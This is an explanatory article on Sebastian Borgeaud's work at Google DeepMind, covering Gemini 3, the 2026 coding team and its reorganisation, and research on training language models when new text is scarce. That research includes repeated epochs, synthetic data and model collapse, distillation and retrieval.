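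Gemini 3 was the best evidence for Borgeaud's view, since it overtook its rivals a year after Sutskever's talk. Oriol Vinyals, one of Gemini's technical leads, attributed its success to better pretraining and post-training. But Google did not publish how much training compute it used. If it used ten times as much as for Gemini 2.5, a scaling law would have predicted much of the improvement in pretraining. If it used about the same amount, most of the credit should go to architecture and data, as Borgeaud claimed. In either case, some of the gain came from post-training, which the scaling laws do not cover.

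Gemini 3 is good evidence that models had not stopped improving, but much weaker evidence about why they improve. Google could show more about the cause by training two modest models with the same compute, one with the Gemini 2.5 method and one with the Gemini 3 method, and publishing both losses.

### The move to coding

In April 2026 Google DeepMind put Borgeaud in charge of a new team of researchers and engineers to make Gemini better at programming. The Information first reported this, and The Decoder and Capital Brief's *Google launches strike team to improve AI coding models* repeated the report. The team concentrated on long tasks, such as writing a program from scratch, in which a model has to read files and work out what the user wants. Google researchers thought Anthropic's coding tools were better than their own.

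Google co-founder Sergey Brin and DeepMind chief technology officer Koray Kavukcuoglu took part directly. In an internal memo, Brin wrote that Google had to "turn our models into primary developers" of code. He told employees this was a step towards AI that can improve itself, since a strong coding agent, combined with AI that handles mathematics and experiments, might eventually do much of AI researchers' work.

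According to The Information's sources, Google was also relying more on models trained on its internal code, which is very different from the public code coding models usually learn from. Google can't release those models, but its engineers can use them to build the models it does release. Much of this work was familiar to someone who had come from pretraining, because it again involved finding data that would improve the model.

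The team changed again within months. On 25 June The Information's *Why Google Is Overhauling Its AI Coding Team* (2026) described a "permanent restructuring". According to a Chinese news flash summarising that report, Wallstreetcn's *谷歌正对新的AI编码工具“突击队”进行重组*, Google wanted the team to change how it trains its models to make them better at coding and other work, such as making presentations.

Borgeaud also moved to California. In August, The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026) reported that Google was concentrating its AI leadership there. That month, Kavukcuoglu took over running DeepMind from Demis Hassabis, and Dean and Vinyals left the company. Neither *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle* (Cai, 2026) nor *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026)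 mentions Borgeaud, and it is unclear whether he still leads the coding team.

### How his forecasts fared

Across the field, the first eight months of 2026 fit Borgeaud's expectation that progress would not slow for at least a year. Cai reported that Gemini 3 led only briefly before new models from Anthropic and OpenAI overtook it. In April, as Anthropic pulled ahead with a preview of its Claude Mythos model, Brin urged hundreds of employees to move faster. The quick change of leaders shows that progress continued, though it doesn't measure the pace.

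It also does not show that pretraining produced the gains. They could have come from post-training or from letting models reason for longer, so Sutskever could accept that all the gains are real and still hold that pretraining contributes less each year.

Google's own year was much worse. In May 2026 it announced Gemini 3.5 Pro and promised to release it in June, but Nolan reported that by August the company had missed three deadlines for it. Google's strongest released model at that point, Gemini 3.6 Flash, ranked behind models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and one or two Chinese laboratories on an index of overall performance from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis.

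Google stalled but its rivals didn't, which suggests that pretraining had not hit a general limit. People inside the company gave more ordinary explanations. One DeepMind engineer told Nolan that Google had neglected coding since the summer of 2025, when it was busy protecting its search traffic and trying to beat OpenAI at chat. Gemini 3, which put Google in the lead months later, therefore already had the weakness that would lose Google that position. Cai's sources also blamed a shortage of computing capacity, disagreements among Gemini's many project leaders and a slow bureaucracy. These sources are anonymous, and some may have had grievances, but Google acknowledged that it needed to improve at coding and agentic work.

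The shortage of computing capacity matters for Borgeaud's argument because a scaling law shows what a company would gain from more compute, but the company still has to find the chips. Google's cloud customers wanted the same ones. Google pledged to spend up to $205 billion in 2026 to support its AI plans, which suggests that its executives, at least, still expected scaling to be worth the money.

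Google also said it had begun training the next generation, Gemini 4, while Gemini 3.5 Pro was still unreleased. In August, Hassabis wrote in Google's *The next chapter of our AI momentum* of "great progress" on the company's new models, including Gemini 4.

Borgeaud also expected AI agents to speed up his team's work considerably within the next year by running and monitoring experiments, analysing data and collecting results. In remarks that TeamDay quotes, he called forming hypotheses and designing new experiments "the interesting part" and expected people to keep doing it.

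According to one of Cai's sources, Brin wanted to go further and pushed Google to put resources into recursive self-improvement, the point at which AI would form the hypotheses too and could improve without human intervention.

Pretraining would be a hard field to automate so fully, because researchers seldom get quick answers. A promising result on a small model may disappear in a large one or after post-training, and finding out can take a lot of compute. People's judgement about which ideas to test in a large run may therefore stay valuable even after agents take over the routine work.

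## Training when new data is limited (2023–2026)

Chinchilla's law calls for about 20 tokens of training data per parameter, so a laboratory that follows it needs more text as its compute grows. In December 2025 Borgeaud said on The MAD Podcast that developers had long worked as if data were unlimited but were now entering a data-limited regime, in which compute grows faster than the supply of useful new data. He compared this to the years before large language models, when researchers trained image classifiers on fixed collections of photographs, and thought some methods from that time would become useful again. Choosing data well also becomes more important, as do small experiments that test whether a change to the data has helped.

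When the field began, it was reasonable to assume that training data was effectively unlimited, because an early language model could use only a tiny part of the web. Noam Shazeer, one of Gemini's leads, recalled in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Jeff Dean & Noam Shazeer* that language modelling had attracted him partly because there was "roughly infinite training data out there".

### How much text is left

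*Will we run out of data?* (2024), by Villalobos, Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI, gives the best-known estimate of the supply of training text. They started from the size of Google's index, about 250 billion pages with some 7,000 bytes of plain text each. At roughly four bytes per token, and after allowing for the uncertainty in each number, they estimated that the indexed web holds 510 trillion tokens, with a range of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. They judged that developers could train on 10% to 40% of this text, after removing duplicates, without much loss of quality. Because models can learn from the same text more than once, they multiplied the supply by up to five, which gave an effective stock of about 300 trillion tokens.

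The largest training sets with published sizes then held about 15 trillion tokens, and dataset sizes had been growing about 2.4-fold a year. Villalobos and colleagues forecast that a single training run would use the whole stock between 2026 and 2032, most likely around 2028. A run with compute C needs √(20C/6) tokens by Chinchilla's ratio, so a run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, the level they expected in 2028, would need about 400 trillion.

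Most developers now use far more text per parameter than Chinchilla's ratio, so the stock of text will run out sooner. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that if developers trained at 100 times the ratio, they would use up the stock by 2025. Reiner Pope's rough estimate for current models was also about 100 times, or 150 to 200 trillion tokens. If he is right, the largest runs already use close to all the good text on the indexed web, counted without repetition, and Borgeaud's remark came at about the time this version of the forecast would have predicted. Outsiders cannot check the estimate because Google, OpenAI and Anthropic no longer publish the size of their training sets, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

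In 2022 the same group wrongly predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2024. They had counted books, papers and similar sources as about half of the good text. Other researchers then showed that carefully filtered web pages could work better than such collections, which made the estimated supply of usable text about five times larger. Evidence that models can train on the same text more than once raised the estimate again. The predicted date can still change, because what counts as usable text depends on technique.

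The argument that data limits training doesn't depend much on the date, however. Stanford HAI estimated that AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If training compute grew at that rate, training under Chinchilla's law would need about 1.8 times as much text each year as the year before. Villalobos and colleagues thought the indexed web was growing by 10% a year at most.

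Jeff Dean's reported doubt that data was running out rested on unused video. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that the world's stock of video was equivalent to 1,350 trillion tokens and its stock of images to 300 trillion, and concluded that this was too little to prevent a shortage. Adding both to the raw text would make the supply about four times larger. If the amount of data used for training grew 2.4-fold a year, the addition would last less than two years, even if a token of video taught a model as much as a token of text. The video figure is also uncertain because it assumes about 30 tokens per second of footage, and splitting the same footage into more tokens would raise the count without giving a model any more footage to learn from.

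A laboratory that runs out of text can still make its model larger. Suppose it trains a 15-trillion-parameter model on 300 trillion tokens, which is Chinchilla's ratio. By the corrected formula, the model's limited size adds about 0.013 to the loss and the limited text adds about 0.010. Adding parameters can remove only the 0.013. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that making models larger could provide the equivalent of up to a hundredfold increase in compute before progress levelled off. However, the resulting models would be very expensive to run.

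### Repeating scarce text

A cheaper response is to go through the same text several times. Each complete pass is called an epoch. In 2023 Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues trained about 400 models to measure what the extra passes were worth, and changed Chinchilla's formula to match. In place of the number of training tokens D, they used an effective number D′:

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

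U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and R* is a constant of about 15.4 that they fitted to their runs. Four passes over a text are then worth about as much as one pass over 3.7 times as much new text. Sixteen passes are worth about 10.6 times as much and 40 passes about 15.2 times, and more passes can never raise this above 16.4 times. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) summarises the result as showing that about four passes do almost no harm compared with fresh text, useful gains continue to about 16, and they end at about 40.

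In this formula, an extra pass can stop helping but can never make the model worse. Real models can overfit, meaning they learn the peculiarities of their training text and predict other text less well. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) adds a separate penalty for overfitting, fitted to hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters. Larger models overfitted sooner. Past a threshold that depended on the amount of data, more passes made the model worse, and the compute was better used to train a larger one.

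*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the four-pass rule. By its formula, the rule holds for models of about 3 billion parameters trained near Chinchilla's ratio, and the best number of passes falls as models get larger or train on more tokens per parameter. Applying the formula to leading models, which are larger and train on more tokens per parameter, is an extrapolation. If it holds, Epoch AI's estimate of the effective stock is too high, because it relies partly on the assumption that the biggest models can reuse their text several times.

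Both results depend on how developers train the models. A common defence against overfitting is weight decay, which pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each step, so a parameter stays large only if the data keeps pushing it there. In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws*, strong weight decay reduced overfitting by about 70%. It makes results somewhat worse when data is plentiful, so it helps only once a developer has enough compute to repeat the text many times.

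*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) distinguishes the problem Muennighoff's team studied, in which both compute and unique text are limited, from one in which only text is limited. Researchers at Stanford studied the second problem in *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025). They tried to find the lowest loss they could reach with 200 million tokens and unlimited compute. With ordinary settings, more passes over the data and more parameters eventually made the models worse, but when the researchers used about 30 times the usual weight decay, the loss kept falling as models grew. It fell smoothly enough for them to estimate its limit.

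They then trained several models separately on the same text and averaged their predictions. The models make somewhat different mistakes, which partly cancel out. The best combination of methods was projected to reach a loss that the standard approach would have needed about five times as much text to reach. Running many models takes a lot of compute, so the team trained a single smaller model to imitate the group. It was an eighth of the group's size and kept 83% of the benefit from averaging.

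This is the best evidence that Borgeaud was right about older methods, since weight decay and averaging were both standard practice when image datasets were small. But the experiments used only 200 million tokens, less than a millionth of Epoch AI's estimated stock. The team's scaling laws predict that the advantage will persist with more data, but nobody has published a test near Gemini's scale. The approach also uses extra compute to make up for limited data, and Google was short of compute as well in 2026.

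Developers can also get more from limited text by choosing it more carefully. OLMo 3.1 Think, an open model with 32 billion parameters, matched xAI's Grok 4, which is almost 90 times larger, on several tests. Stanford HAI credited OLMo's performance to pruning, deduplication and curation of its training data. Villalobos and colleagues had expected only modest gains from data selection. The OLMo comparison doesn't show how much data selection helps, because the model also went through post-training for reasoning, which can greatly raise test scores by itself.

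### Synthetic data

Developers can also have a model write new training text or rewrite existing text. Borgeaud considered such synthetic data useful but easy to misuse, because it can harm a model without anyone noticing. The text usually reads well, and someone reading one document at a time can't see that it lacks the variety of the original. Borgeaud advised teams to test synthetic data in small controlled experiments before using it in a large run.

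In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in *Nature* how the loss of variety can build up. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it write a replacement for the whole training set, trained the next model on that, and so on. The text got worse with each generation, a process they called model collapse. Given a prompt about medieval church building, the ninth model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

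Rare subjects disappear first. Suppose that one document in 1,000 is about beavers, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly generates 1,000 documents to train its successor. There is a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) that none of them is about beavers. If that happens, the next model never learns about beavers and can't write about them for later models. Common subjects take the place of rare ones, so the text becomes more uniform with every generation. Each model's errors also enter the next model's training data.

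Developers don't usually throw away their human-written text, though. Also in 2024, Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues repeated the cycle while keeping all the earlier data, and the collapse disappeared. Their clearest result is for linear regression, the fitting of a straight-line relation to noisy data. If each generation's data replaces the last, the error after n generations is n times the error of the first. If the data accumulates, it is

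1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

times the first error, which never exceeds 1.65. After ten generations the error is therefore 10 times the original in one case and 1.55 times in the other. Small transformers trained on children's stories behaved in much the same way.

The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. When Shumailov's team kept a random 10% of the original articles in each generation, the damage was much smaller. Gerstgrasser's team showed that synthetic data needn't ruin a model, but didn't show that it helps. In their formula, later models are slightly worse than the first even when the data accumulates.

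Nobody labels web text as human-written or model-generated, so the real data is hard to identify and keep. Dean reportedly said at NeurIPS 2025 that text from weaker models was appearing online and could hurt training, and that Google spent a lot of time on filtering.

The largest study of gains from synthetic text is a 2025 paper by Feiyang Kang and colleagues, who trained more than 1,000 models on web text, synthetic text and mixtures of the two. The synthetic text was either web pages that a model had rephrased or new text in the style of a textbook. Training on rephrased pages alone was no faster than training on ordinary ones. But when a third of the text was rephrased and the rest was ordinary, models given a large amount of data reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster. Textbook-style text alone led to clearly higher losses on many kinds of writing. Rephrasing presumably works better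 because the facts and the range of subjects still come from people.

This supports Borgeaud's advice to test first, since two plausible kinds of synthetic text had very different effects. Stanford HAI is cautious about the field as a whole. It says that mixing synthetic and real data can speed up training a great deal, but that there is still no definitive evidence that synthetic data can make up for a shortage of real data in pretraining.

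Borgeaud left open whether a model trained on synthetic data can become better than the model that generated the data. If it can't, synthetic data can help smaller models catch up but can't improve the best ones. The Stanford team found one small case where it can, when they trained a model on the original text mixed with text generated by a teacher model of the same size. The student reached a lower loss than its teacher. The teacher was trained only on the original text, so the student must have learned more from the same information.

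A student model can learn more when something other than the teacher checks its work. A program can run its code and a proof checker can reject its bad proofs, so the student trains only on attempts that succeeded. Villalobos and colleagues pointed out that DeepMind's AlphaGeometry learned geometry entirely from synthetic data. It is less clear how to do this for history or ordinary conversation, where no program can reliably tell a good answer from a bad one. The ability to check code automatically may be one reason Google's coding team, which Borgeaud went on to lead, suited his interest in scarce data.

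Besides learning from synthetic text, a model can learn from a larger one through distillation. The smaller model is trained on the probability that the larger model gives every possible next token, which is much more informative than the single token that came next. Dean has said that this lets a small model benefit from many passes over the same data, and that Google has used distillation to bring its small Flash models close to the performance of its largest.

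### Retrieval after RETRO

RETRO, with its database of trillions of tokens, had offered another way to cope with limited training data, because a model that can look up a fact doesn't need to be trained on it often enough to memorise it. How well this works depends on where RETRO's gains came from. In 2023 Tobias Norlund and colleagues rebuilt the model and concluded that most of the gains came from tokens that the test text shared with the retrieved passages, whereas Borgeaud's team had attributed only a modest part to leakage.

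Both findings can be true. Even the strictest leakage test by Borgeaud's team left in many short overlaps, such as a name or a date, and Norlund's team found that even a limited overlap could lower the loss considerably. When someone wants the right date, the model should copy it from a good source. Copying matters more for the claim that retrieval can replace parameters, because copying a name doesn't help with a problem that requires reasoning.

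Another 2023 reconstruction, a larger one by Boxin Wang and colleagues at Nvidia, fits this explanation. They trained versions with up to 9.5 billion parameters and a database of 330 billion tokens. RETRO clearly beat ordinary models on tasks that need knowledge and was about equal on the rest. Its text was also much less repetitive. When they put the most relevant passage into the main network's input, alongside the question, and passed the others through RETRO's encoder, the score on RETRO's question-answering test rose by 8.6 points. This confirmed the original team's suspicion that their model made too little use of the passages it retrieved.

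In 2024 Rulin Shao and colleagues kept RETRO's idea of a very large database but dropped its special layers. They gave ordinary language models a database of 1.4 trillion tokens and placed the retrieved passages in front of the prompt. Results on text prediction and several other tasks kept improving as the database grew, with no obvious limit. On questions that needed knowledge, a small model with the database beat a larger one without it.

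Leading models now mostly use search as a tool. The model writes a query, a search engine finds pages, and the surrounding software adds text from them to the model's input. The model can then search again. Developers can change the search engine without retraining the model, and users can check the pages the model relied on, both of which were harder with RETRO.

Borgeaud still hoped that developers would eventually train retrieval into models end to end. A bad prediction would then adjust both the search and the model, so that both learned which passages were useful. RETRO's team had instead left the search unchanged during training. Reinforcement learning can already teach a model to write better queries, but the search engine stays the same. Dean described a similar ambition on the Latent Space podcast, saying the ideal would be "can I attend to the Internet while I answer my question".

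### Long context and continual learning

Taken literally, Dean's wish is far out of reach. A model's context is all the text it can take into account at once, and standard attention compares every token in it with every earlier one. For a million tokens, that is about 500 billion comparisons in each layer. Doubling the length quadruples the number of comparisons, and the indexed web is about 500 million times as long as a million-token context. Even if contexts become much longer, models will therefore need some kind of search to choose what to read. Longer contexts also make search more useful, since a model can read more of what the search finds.

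Neither search nor a long context changes the model's parameters, so the model loses the text once it leaves the context, and the next user has to supply it again. Continual learning would let a model keep acquiring knowledge after release. On The MAD Podcast, Borgeaud and his host discussed tools, longer contexts and new training methods as possible routes to it. In the same month, Dean reportedly regretted that Gemini 3 couldn't learn this way. *How to Build the Future*, an interview with Demis Hassabis, also lists continual learning among the unsolved problems.

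One difficulty is that a model can forget old skills as it learns new ones, as Flamingo did when its team let training change the language model. Another is that a month of news, or one company's documents, is tiny next to a pretraining set, so a model learning from it has limited data however much text remains on the web. The Stanford team's methods also helped in a similar setting, where the team continued training an existing model on mathematical text. Repeating the data and averaging several models gave the same benefit as ordinary training on 17.5 times as much text.
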